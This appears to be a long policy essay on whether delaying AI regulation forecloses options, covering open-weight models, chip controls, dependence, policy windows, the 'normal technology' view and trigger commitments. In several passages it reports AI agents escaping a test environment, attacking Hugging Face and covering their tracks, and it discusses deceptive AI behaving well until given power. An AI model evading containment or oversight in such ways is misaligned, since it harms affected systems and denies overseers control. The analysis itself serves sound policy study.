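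If the four-month estimate is right, a company that withholds a capability delays public access to it by about four months, unless somebody also restrains open-weight developers. The gap for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter. General tests measure little of a model's ability to help with pathogens, for example, and a developer can leave the relevant material out of the training data.

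Governments have shown that they can still restrict closed models quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks that year to comply with US export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. The government could act well within four months because each model had a single owner within its reach.

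Publishing a model's weights ends the chance to control that model, but governments can still decide what to do about next year's. Bernardi and colleagues concede that limits on whichever models are the most capable may remain feasible even after limits on a fixed level of capability have stopped working. How much this helps depends on the danger. If a model needs only a certain level of skill to help someone make a pathogen, controlling the most capable models delays the problem only until ordinary models reach that level. If the main danger is an AI that can outwit the people overseeing it, the most capable models are the most important to control, and a few large companies will probably still own them.

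Governments and companies could also try to lengthen the gap. Amodei wants better protection against the theft of models and against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of someone else's. But Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic as saying that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", so one of the leading advocates of urgency does not ask governments to block the most obvious way for others to obtain capable models. The evidence that governments lose a means of control by waiting is strongest for restrictions on a fixed capability.

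### The supply of chips

Training a frontier model takes a very large number of advanced chips, and only a few companies can make them. One Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print the finest circuits. The US has used this bottleneck to restrict exports to China for several years. Amodei wants tighter restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a December 2026 commentary, lists three bills he supports for this purpose.

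Governments lose control over chips more slowly than control over models because developers keep needing more chips. The Centre for Future Generations cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold every year since 2010. Suppose a developer's need for computing power quadruples each year and chips do not improve. If a government cut off the developer's chip supply today, it would have a quarter of the chips it needed after one year and a sixteenth after two.

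But that developer would still make progress. The same analysis estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so a fixed set of chips can do the work of three sets after one year and 27 after three. A country without new chips would fall further behind the frontier every year, but it would eventually reach any level of capability that the leaders had passed. The leaders can therefore stay ahead without being able to keep a given capability from everyone else, as with open-weight models.

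Export controls also give the restricted country a strong reason to build its own chip industry. That takes years, and how long the controls remain effective probably depends more on factories and machine tools than on developments in AI.

Chips are easier to find than software, which makes them attractive for enforcing an international agreement. Satellites can spot a large data centre but, as the Centre for Future Generations notes, they can't show whether the people inside are training a harmless language model or a weapon, so an inspector would need access to the building or the chips. Building inspection tools into chips at the factory would be much easier than retrofitting millions of them later. Delay therefore makes control harder, though each new generation of chips gives governments another opportunity to add these tools.

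### The political weight of the industry

On this view, a law that could pass today might be impossible to pass in five years. A young industry has few allies in parliament, but as it grows, its shareholders, its employees and the towns that host its data centres all come to have something to lose from strict rules.

The wealth of AI companies and their political allies adds to this worry. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), which calls it the largest such sale in history. Leading the Future, a US political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules. The Centre for Future Generations says large technology companies have repeatedly threatened to withdraw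 their services from whole regions as a bargaining tactic.

So far, though, the industry has not won consistently. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. A year later the government was restricting the products of the two leading companies, and by November the head of one of them was asking for a law that would let officials block his models. In some respects 2026 was a better year for regulation than 2025, which is not what we would expect if political control were simply weakening as the industry grew.

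Companies may also use their influence to get weak rules, which is harder to notice than outright opposition. According to the December commentary, evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that companies promised, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets. A law written to suit the companies could be worse than a delay because it would be hard to replace.

The bluntest opposition to a slowdown came from governments. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that President Trump turned down Amodei's September proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", while Beijing dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". Rivalry between states might grow or fade over the next few years. The argument about the industry's growing weight would require that rivalry to get worse each year that governments wait, which isn't obviously the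 case.

### Dependence on AI

Entrenchment, the mechanism in Collingridge's dilemma, could end the chance to adopt a measure even if nobody lobbied against it. Bernardi and colleagues describe how relying on AI might lead organisations to rely on it more. AI systems would produce work and records that people find increasingly hard to check unaided, so organisations would bring in AI auditors and come to rely on those too. They also suggest that governments would find the early stages of job losses easier to manage than the mass discontent that might follow.

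AI companies are among the organisations most dependent on AI so far. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Taking the model away from Anthropic's engineers would be expensive, and even more expensive if the company stopped hiring people who could do the work without it.

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a rough test of how dependent customers have become on AI. Two leading models were unavailable for several weeks, and the government could tolerate the disruption. But customers could presumably switch to another model, and the suspension came before anyone had built much around the new ones. It shows that a regulator can withdraw a particular model soon after release. It would be harder to withdraw all frontier models from a country whose hospitals and tax offices had used them for ten years.

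Dependence on a technology mostly threatens measures that would take it away. Countries inspect the electricity and banking industries closely, partly because so much depends on them. Once AI is everywhere, governments may find audits, incident reports and backup procedures easier to justify, but they would find a ban much harder. People who want a halt therefore have more reason to fear delay than people who want inspections do.

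### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI systems take over AI research, the time between the first sign of a dangerous capability and its arrival could shrink while legislatures work at their usual speed. *Pacing the Frontier* is mainly concerned with this possibility. The faster pace would also undermine premise three's remedy, because a measure that took two years to build would have to handle models several generations newer than those it was designed for.

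The process has started, though its size is uncertain. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) seems to describe the same finding, which it attributes to METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, but it reports a nearly twofold speed-up with help from AI. Only the second report credits AI with the gain, and a company can also move faster than last year because it has hired people and bought chips.

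A doubling is also far from a runaway process. Anthropic itself says that full self-improvement is "not inevitable", and writing code to order is still different from deciding what is worth investigating. The blogger technologik, in *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, separates faster progress in models from faster change in the economy, which depends on adoption and faces other practical obstacles that better models may not remove. This is a good reason to expect more time to deal with job losses. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because an agent can break into a computer before anyone adopts it, and the July incident began in a company's own tests.

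Amodei's proposed law might require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and may lengthen it. If each generation takes six months to build, a 14-day wait lengthens the development cycle by about 8%, and a 90-day wait by about half. If AI cut the building time to two weeks, the 14-day wait would double the cycle and the 90-day wait would make it more than seven times as long. However fast research became, a company could complete at most 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait and four with a 90-day wait.

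A 14-day limit of this kind has little effect while progress is slow and a large effect if progress becomes very fast. Companies are more likely to accept it before they know which of them it would hurt, so there is a good case for passing it early, even for someone who doubts that recursive self-improvement will ever lead to very fast progress. However, a company could weaken the limit by making each generation a bigger leap, and a rival abroad could ignore it.

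### Political windows reopen

The main counter-argument is that governments can also gain chances to control AI as time passes. A proposal that is hopeless this year may pass easily after a disaster.

The political scientist John Kingdon explained why in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three streams that run largely independently. In one, problems compete for officials' attention. In another, specialists develop and refine proposals, often for years before anyone wants them. The third is politics, meaning elections, changes of personnel and the public mood. A policy window opens when the three come together, with a recognised problem, a workable proposal and politicians who want to act. Advocates whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs keep their proposals ready for such moments. The window usually closes soon, as attention moves on or the people in office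 change, but another may open later.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines focusing events, which can open these windows. He defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and becomes known to the public and officials at almost the same time. Congress had failed for more than a decade to agree on a law about oil spills, but it passed one in August 1990, after the oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Disasters don't always have this effect. Birkland found that hurricanes changed the agenda less than earthquakes, partly because earthquakes had a better organised community of specialists pressing for reform.

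The summer of 2026 fits this account fairly well. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that the *Pacing the Frontier* letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. The letter had over a thousand signatures and was probably under way before the disclosure, so the incident gave an existing proposal a much larger audience. In the same week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI might have to slow down to give society time "to harden". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) said that support for pacing had reached a historic tipping point. Even the Centre for Future Generations, which warns of a closing window, suggests that serious international cooperation may become possible only after a bad enough incident.

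So the claim that political will only gets harder to find seems wrong. But a policy window helps only if the measure would still work when the window opens. A shock can quickly produce a majority for restricting open-weight models, but the restriction can't recall a model that thousands of people have already copied. Kingdon's argument therefore answers the worry about the industry's political weight well but the worry about published models poorly.

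### Would a warning come in time?

Officials might not recognise the event as a warning. Amodei admits that the Hugging Face attack is easy to dismiss, because it did little damage and people can blame it on one careless company. Alberto mentions that the year's hacks can be read either as the behaviour of an uncontrollable technology or as ordinary negligence across the industry. The remedy depends on which reading is right, since better security might be enough to fix negligence.

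The warning could also come too late. Congress passed the oil spill law 17 months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, which was quick for Congress. If Amodei's fears are right, the damaging swarm could be possible between March and September 2027, about 8 to 14 months after the July attack. An equally fast response to that attack would still come after the swarm became possible. His dates are a personal worry, though, and on slower timelines the same response would come years before the swarm was possible.

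A government's chance of getting a warning in time to act on it depends on how common warnings are compared with catastrophes. Suppose that warnings happen at random once every two years on average and catastrophes once every twenty, and that a government needs 18 months after a warning to protect itself completely. The chance that a warning comes first and leaves enough time is then about 84%. If officials recognise only half the warnings, it falls only to 77%. But if catastrophes are as frequent as warnings, one every two years, the chance is just 24% even when officials recognise every warning. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that people who disagree about whether it is reckless to wait for a warning may agree about politics and differ about how dangerous the next few years are.

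Laws written in a crisis can be bad laws. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one signatory of the letter prefers a planned approach to a panicked response. Kingdon's account supports this, because legislators in a hurry tend to take up whatever proposal is ready. If nobody works out before a crisis how to verify a slowdown, there will be no time to do it properly afterwards.

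Slow harms may never produce this kind of warning, because a focusing event has to be sudden. People lose skills, trust or influence over an economy gradually, and there is no particular day on which they become too dependent on AI to do without it. If Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is right, the first event dramatic enough to make a legislature act could be the one that triggers the collapse.

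## The view that institutions can adapt as AI spreads

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to change the economy over decades, which would give institutions time to adjust. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, presents this as the median outcome and doesn't attach a probability to it. If they are right, governments have less reason to fear losing their best options soon and more to fear the damage that hasty restrictions could do.

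*AI as Normal Technology* uses "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can and should control, and that controlling it requires neither drastic policies nor a technical breakthrough. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since the paper also counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies. Critics on both sides of the debate over AI object to the word. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it the wrong word for a gradual path to machines that could replace people in much of what they do. Watters (2026) rejects the label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education.

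### Why AI might spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention, innovation, adoption, and diffusion. Invention produces new methods, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of that use. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank give an example from software, in which language models were the invention, AI code editors are a product, and the early adopters are individuals who use the editors to make simple apps.

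Progress at one step doesn't guarantee progress at the next. Electric power barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. Much of a firm's knowledge about its own work is unwritten, so fitting an AI product to each workplace takes trial and error. People also need time to change their habits, even though a company can release software to everyone in a day.

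Narayanan and Kapoor think AI spreads most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these rely on statistical techniques that are decades old. More complex models can fail in ways that are hard to spot beforehand. For example, the health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which indicated the diagnosis in old records but didn't help with patients nobody had diagnosed yet.

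Learning through practice in the real world also takes time. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in harder conditions and collect better data. This took more than two decades because developers couldn't put unsafe cars on public roads.

### What the adoption figures show

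In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, which asked the same question both times, the share using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. ChatGPT, meanwhile, reportedly reached 1.2 billion weekly users, roughly one person in seven worldwide. The first figure measures use by businesses and the second measures use by individuals, so AI can seem slow to spread by one and extremely fast by the other.

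The Census and ChatGPT figures measure how many firms or people use AI, not how much work it does. The Census figure is the share of American firms that report using AI, so a bakery that uses it to write advertisements counts the same as a bank that has rebuilt its whole back office around it. A firm may also answer no even though its employees use chatbots on their own phones. The ChatGPT figure counts people anywhere who use that one product for any purpose, including someone who asks for a single recipe a week.

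Narayanan and Kapoor cite an earlier study, which estimated that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In an office of 100 people who each work 40 hours a week, if 40 of them use AI for half an hour a week, adoption is 40%, but AI is involved in only 20 of the office's 4,000 working hours, or 0.5%. The study also estimated a gain in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which works out at a 25% gain for each hour of use.

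The same study found that generative AI had spread faster than personal computers, which reached 20% of adults within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that chatbots are cheap or free while computers were expensive, and that the comparison ignores how many hours people spend using them. Both objections seem fair. They make the comparison less certain, but they don't show that AI is spreading slowly.

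The firm figures don't settle the matter either. If the share of American firms using AI kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach half by about March 2031. If it kept growing by 22% every eight months, it would reach half by spring 2029. Either would be much quicker than electricity's 40 years, but that period ran until factories became more productive, not until they first installed a motor. To test the claim properly, we would need to know how many firms have reorganised their work around AI, which the Census question doesn't measure.

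The economy as a whole has been fairly calm. Derek Thompson's article *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) asks whether AI is a normal technology. Kapoor and Narayanan say the journalist agrees with them about jobs, because unemployment is below 5%, economic growth is average, and employment and wages have been rising even in some jobs that seemed vulnerable.

This calm is weak evidence about what comes next. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy suddenly in 2030 would also expect average growth in 2026, so the data fit forecasts of both sudden and gradual change. Narayanan doesn't claim otherwise. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he says the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the continuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He adds that even then, no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. In *A guide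 to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), he and Kapoor warn that readers who adopted their view because GPT-5 was disappointing may have misunderstood it.

### Could agents remove the barriers?

Many of the delays in adoption occur because people have to do the work. An electric motor couldn't redesign a factory, but an AI agent might be able to study a firm's records, rewrite its software and train its staff. If so, electricity would be a poor guide to how fast agents will spread. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six claims, the first of which is that AI will spread slowly. Another is that there are strict speed limits on AI progress. The paper comes from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress.

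The evidence on agents is mixed. In May 2026 Google said a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, point out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google released neither the code nor the logs, so nobody could check whether the agents had copied existing work. But they accept that agents can now work almost unaided for very long periods on certain kinds of task. A later essay, dated August 2026 in its authors' list *The newsletter at a glance*, argues from two case studies that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

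Agents would shorten some delays more than others. Suppose a hospital needs ten years to adopt a technology fully, with six spent reorganising its work and four spent running trials and getting approval. If agents cut the reorganisation to six months, the total falls to four and a half years. However good the agents become, the total can't fall below four years unless the hospital or its regulator accepts less evidence of safety. A marketing agency has no such trials to run, so it could change much faster. It might also lose its customers to a new firm that has used agents from the start and so has nothing to reorganise.

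The claim that AI spreads slowly is most convincing for uses that regulators already watch closely. It is less convincing for ordinary office work, where dependence on AI could grow unnoticed.

### Control at the point of use

Narayanan and Kapoor think both the benefits and the risks of AI come mainly from deployment. On this view, faster invention is not dangerous in itself, and people have a chance to intervene at each step between a new model and its effect on the world.

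Phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords or money, illustrates this view. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information needed to distinguish a marketing campaign from a fraud. Training the model to refuse would therefore block honest users or let criminals through. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work better, and they work whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

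For AI that companies run themselves, Narayanan and Kapoor list controls from other branches of engineering. A system can have access only to the files it needs, stop automatically when a measurement passes a safe limit, or be limited to changes that people can undo. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices to which automated trading probably contributed, new trading curbs included automatic stops like this. The aim is to avoid trusting the AI completely without making a person approve every action, since people who have to approve everything tend to stop checking.

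They also expect dangerous systems to fail before anyone gives them much power. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, and its owner would then switch it off and redesign it. They acknowledge that a deceptive AI could behave well in minor roles and misbehave only later, but they treat this as an engineering problem and expect advances in AI to also help detect deception. This is the weakest part of the argument, because giving an AI more power gradually protects people only if its good behaviour in a minor role is evidence that it will behave well in a major one.

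### Self-driving cars and social media

Companies in a race might skip these precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence that they need not do so is the history of four self-driving car companies:

| Company | Approach to safety | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Cautious deployment and voluntary openness | Became the leader on safety and pulled ahead of Cruise |
| Cruise | More aggressive deployment, with worse safety results | Lost its licence and was due to close in 2025 |
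| Tesla | Aggressive deployment; critics said it used customers as testers | Faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny |
| Uber | Notoriously lax | Had to sell its self-driving unit |

They believe that safety helped determine which companies succeeded, and that regulators helped with fairly light rules backed by the threat of withdrawing a licence. The causal claim is well supported for Cruise, because losing its licence kept it off the road. But four companies are a small sample, and when the essay appeared nobody knew whether Tesla's approach would hurt the company.

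They concede that social media went differently. Competition from TikTok pushed rival platforms to rely more on recommendation algorithms, the market didn't reward safety enough, and regulators were slow. They explain the difference mainly by how easily a harm can be traced to its cause. After a car crash, investigators can usually establish whether the car was at fault, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once, but researchers still disagree about which harms social media causes. Societies have also had more than a century to develop expectations about safe transport. In the early decades of the car, people didn't hold manufacturers responsible for safety.

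Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media, which limits their optimism considerably. In the stock model, the removal share d would be low for harms that nobody can trace. If a diagnostic tool misses tumours, the harm will eventually show up in patients, records and lawsuits. The harm to Li and colleagues' imagined chatbot user, who slowly loses confidence in other people, would not show up in any of these. Institutions might therefore adapt well to traceable harms while untraceable ones build up.

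Narayanan and Kapoor accept that harm can build up. They think that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, the erosion of trust, the decline of the free press and mass surveillance would matter far more than sudden catastrophe. They say this emphasis roughly matches Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, although they doubt that such harms would threaten humanity's existence. They mostly disagree with those who think the time to act is running out about which measures to take and how quickly a drastic one could become necessary.

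### Preparing without knowing which future is coming

A government can't simply compromise between the normal view and the fear of superintelligence, because a defence against one danger may worsen the other. Letting only a few companies build powerful models makes those models easier to supervise but concentrates power. Publishing models spreads that power, but nobody can recall them if they turn out to be uncontrollable. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject choosing between policies by estimating the probability of catastrophe, because there are no similar past cases to count and forecasters' personal estimates differ by orders of magnitude.

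People who hold this view would rather have governments reduce the uncertainty. Governments could pay for research into how criminals actually use AI, require companies to report serious failures, and tell researchers what kinds of evidence would help them make policy. On this view, governments should also consider what a policy would reveal about AI when deciding whether to adopt it.

Alongside this, they recommend building resilience by protecting democratic institutions, hiring technical experts, legally protecting whistleblowers and setting up early-warning systems. They expect these measures to help in every future they consider. They also favour more competition and open-weight models, but admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They say governments should pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course.

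### The case against early rules

Regulation has to sort things into categories, and categories chosen early may be wrong. A law might class all AI in insurance as high-risk, although software that reads scanned forms is much less dangerous than software that rejects claims. It might treat every decision as either automated or human, which would discourage firms from trying new forms of oversight in between. Or it might make the developer of a general model responsible for uses the developer couldn't have foreseen. Once firms have organised themselves around the law, such mistakes become harder to correct.

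Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, concludes that new AI safety laws against catastrophe would be premature because they would aim at the wrong targets. Writing in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economist Amitrajeet Batabyal, who is independent of the two authors, also finds their case compelling and calls it refreshing next to the extremes of hope and fear. Thierer argued along similar lines earlier, criticizing the Collingridge dilemma for its built-in preference for early control.

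Early rules can also favour the largest companies. Suppose a licence to develop capable models costs $5 million a year in audits and legal fees. That is half the revenue of a company earning $10 million and 0.01% of the revenue of one earning $50 billion. With fewer competitors, more organisations would use the same model and be exposed to the same flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with the 2000s, when so many computers ran Microsoft Windows that malicious programs could spread from one to the next.

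These are good arguments against detailed rules and expensive licences. They are much weaker against a duty to report accidents, which would be cheap and would help officials choose better categories later. A legislature can also exempt small companies or give a law an expiry date. Narayanan and Kapoor call the choice between regulation and innovation a false one. Their examples include a 2000 US law that made electronic signatures valid and so helped online trade grow, and 2016 rules for small drones, after which registrations rose rapidly. Some people have used their essay to oppose regulation more broadly than it does.

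### Extraordinary intervention

Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's view on jobs but not on safety. He thinks AI is abnormal because even its developers don't know what dangerous abilities a new model will have. In his view, this could justify stopping companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan reply in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026).

On this view, three features make a measure more extraordinary, and the more of them it has, the stronger the justification it needs. The first is that it restricts people because of expected harm rather than harm that has happened, especially when a milder measure would do. The second is that it restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as the makers of a product that a criminal might misuse. The third is that it bypasses the ordinary process of government, for example through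 an emergency declaration.

By this standard, they consider voluntary testing before release fairly mild and export controls on chips modest. The US government's suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models would probably rank higher, because it was mainly precautionary and restricted the developer rather than any attacker. Whether it bypassed the ordinary process is debatable, since it relied on existing export controls.

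Kapoor and Narayanan fear that measures to limit the spread of AI capabilities would have to keep expanding. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though enriched uranium is hard to obtain. The methods for building AI are widely known, so a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to commercial models, and perhaps eventually what researchers could publish or where they could work. It would have to do the same for the next powerful digital technology.

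They see this as a danger to liberal democracy, because the state would be limiting what people may build and publish based on predictions that many reasonable people reject. They give two examples from the United States. The first draft of a 1995 bill, introduced after the Oklahoma City bombing, would have made it a crime to post bomb-making instructions online. Congress later passed a narrower version that covered people who knowingly helped with a crime. The government also tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials eventually reversed those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

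Kapoor and Narayanan propose instead to strengthen whatever an attacker would target. In the early years of the internet, computer worms did billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers could bring down major websites. Companies responded with safer browsers, faster repairs and payments to people who reported flaws. Software for finding flaws has been freely available for years. It searches far faster than any person, and defenders have benefited from it because they know their own systems better than outsiders do. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to extend this kind of protection to schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses. Against biological attacks, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

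### How quickly misuse could arrive

Kapoor and Narayanan concede in the same essay that slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from attackers. A criminal doesn't have to retrain staff or satisfy a regulator before using a new model. Their argument about misuse therefore depends on whether defenders can keep up, and they accept that AI could give attackers the advantage, at least for a while.

Attackers can also succeed with less reliable tools. In *Do humans know when to stop?*, Nageswaran reports an argument by John Burn-Murdoch and Sarah O'Connor of the Financial Times that AI becomes dangerous long before it is useful enough to replace workers. A payroll system that works one time in ten is useless, but an attacker whose AI breaks into one target in ten has a 99.5% chance of breaking into at least one of 50 targets, if the attempts are independent.

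This makes a short delay more valuable than the case against restrictions implies. Suppose hospitals need six months to repair the flaws that a new model can find. If attackers get the model at the same time as the hospitals, the hospitals are exposed for six months. If the hospitals get it four months before attackers, roughly Epoch AI's estimate of the gap before open-weight models catch up, they are exposed for two months. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that early testing could give defenders time, but argue that the time is wasted unless somebody uses it to make repairs.

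The weakest point in this view, as its proponents acknowledge, is whether governments will build resilience to AI's risks. Resilience requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and local authorities to act together, while a restriction on AI companies may need only an order from the president. They think decades of added procedure have weakened the US government's ability to build resilience, and they call its efforts underwhelming. Brianna Rosen, who directs a programme on cyber policy at Oxford, is more pessimistic. In Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before*, she says that earlier technologies are poor guides to AI's speed and scale, and that governments lack both the technical staff to oversee AI and visibility into companies' unreleased models.

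### After the incidents of summer 2026

OpenAI's agents were still being tested when they attacked Hugging Face. No customer had adopted them, so none of the checks that come with adoption could apply. This poses a difficulty for the view that most of the risk arises at deployment.

Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter addressed the problem in September in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in one field, such as hacking, while remaining weak in others.

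They still regard the attack as mainly a security failure. Researchers distinguish alignment, which changes the AI system itself so that it is less likely to do harm, from control, which puts safeguards around it. According to the September essay, known control methods would have prevented the attack, but OpenAI didn't use them. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, also blames people, and says OpenAI noticed warning signs months earlier but didn't act on them. She objects to describing the agents as a civilisation or a conspiracy because she thinks this distracts from the company's responsibility.

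Someone can blame the company and still think the danger is serious. If a leading developer ignored known precautions and its own warning signs, it is harder to believe that commercial self-interest will keep AI under control. Narayanan and Kapoor have moved toward this view. They now want companies to be legally liable for what their agents do, and they propose standards for how AI companies run themselves as a way to pace frontier AI development. They also say that the possibility of widespread AI hacking calls for urgent action, a position closer to Amodei's than the one in their first essay.

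They think the incidents support them on one point. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from able to do serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks, and the public reacted fiercely, which is how gradual adaptation should begin. But people are most likely to catch clumsy agents, so the incidents are weak evidence about whether a more skilful agent would give the same warning.

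In the autumn, news of a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, leaked a day before a repair was available. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, calls this probably the worst day in cybersecurity history so far and expects that many small websites will never recover. His account is one commentator's early judgement, and it doesn't establish that AI found the flaw or caused the leak. Still, the episode shows that adaptation can be uneven, because large companies have engineers who can install a repair within hours, while a small site that nobody maintains may stay vulnerable for as long as it is online.

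## The view that governments should build capacity now and act on agreed triggers

Some researchers agree that governments are short of time but don't think the evidence justifies the strongest measures yet. They want governments to hire experts, collect information and write adaptable laws now, so that officials can act quickly if AI proves dangerous.

### Radical optionality

Two legal researchers at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, have set out this position most fully. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, start from four assumptions:

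1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how society should best respond.
3. A technology that powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
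4. Building the institutions to provide that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

The fourth assumption makes preparation urgent, because a government that starts recruiting specialists only after it recognises a danger must either wait for them or act without them.

Winter and Bullock therefore reject leaving AI to the market until a problem appears. They accept that regulators have often done harm, and blame overregulation of nuclear power for deaths from air pollution. But they argue that even people who want fewer rules for nuclear power stations don't want private citizens to buy nuclear weapons. They add that a government surprised by transformative AI would probably regulate it harshly and badly, so companies should want a competent regulator too.

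They reject heavy early rules because governments are poor at predicting technology. In 1992 the US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to regulate home taping, and personal computers made it mostly obsolete almost immediately. They also argue that strict limits in democracies could leave the research to authoritarian states, or delay an AI that might have prevented a pandemic. Finally, they argue that a treaty against frontier AI has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. They wrote this in April 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, so their political forecast may be more out of date than the rest of the essay.

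Supporters of this view mostly propose measures that would place little burden on AI companies. Developers would publish their safety policies and report more sensitive information privately to the government. A reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Auditors would check whether companies followed their own policies. Employees who warned the government of a serious danger would have legal protection even if their employer had broken no law. Governments would pay more for technical staff, test models themselves and help companies protect their models from theft. Congress would not override state AI laws before deciding what should replace them.

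The proposal is radical because Winter and Bullock would devote almost unlimited money and political effort to it. They argue that even a 5% chance of improving the transition to transformative AI would justify this. But the same reasoning would support almost any project with a small chance of helping. Money spent on one project isn't available for another, and political effort is even scarcer. The cheaper measures can be justified without this argument. Watney, in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, also favours policies that increase option value and work across many possible timelines.

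A government may misuse new powers, and Bullock (2026) admits he can't promise otherwise. In their joint essay, Winter and Bullock rely on oversight by elected politicians to limit the danger. A reader replied that the US Supreme Court had just ended the Federal Trade Commission's political independence, which would make it harder to build an expert staff there. Winter and Bullock leave out wider emergency powers because they think the US government has already abused such powers to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute.

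A more basic difficulty is that even a capable government can run out of options. Good staff and information help officials choose among the measures still available, but can't restore those that are gone. Once a model's weights are public, for example, officials can no longer withhold it. Protecting models from theft is one of the few measures on Winter and Bullock's list that directly keeps an option available. Their strategy works best when officials can notice a danger and respond before stronger remedies stop working.

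### How a trigger commitment works

Winter and Bullock suggest trigger commitments, which are promises to take a stated measure once somebody observes a stated condition, as one way to keep rules adaptable. Most writers on AI call them if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), presents them as a way to prepare for dangerous capabilities without slowing the technology unnecessarily. A later paper by Karnofsky (2024) includes a promise to delay deployment if needed.

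The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a model that could help novices make and use weapons of mass destruction. The condition and safeguards in this table follow that example, and the test and the decision rule are invented to complete it:

| Part | Worked example |
|---|---|
| Condition | The model gives novices meaningful help in making and using a biological weapon. |
| Test | Two hundred volunteers attempt a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills. Half use the model and half use only the internet. The test is positive if the model group does significantly better. |
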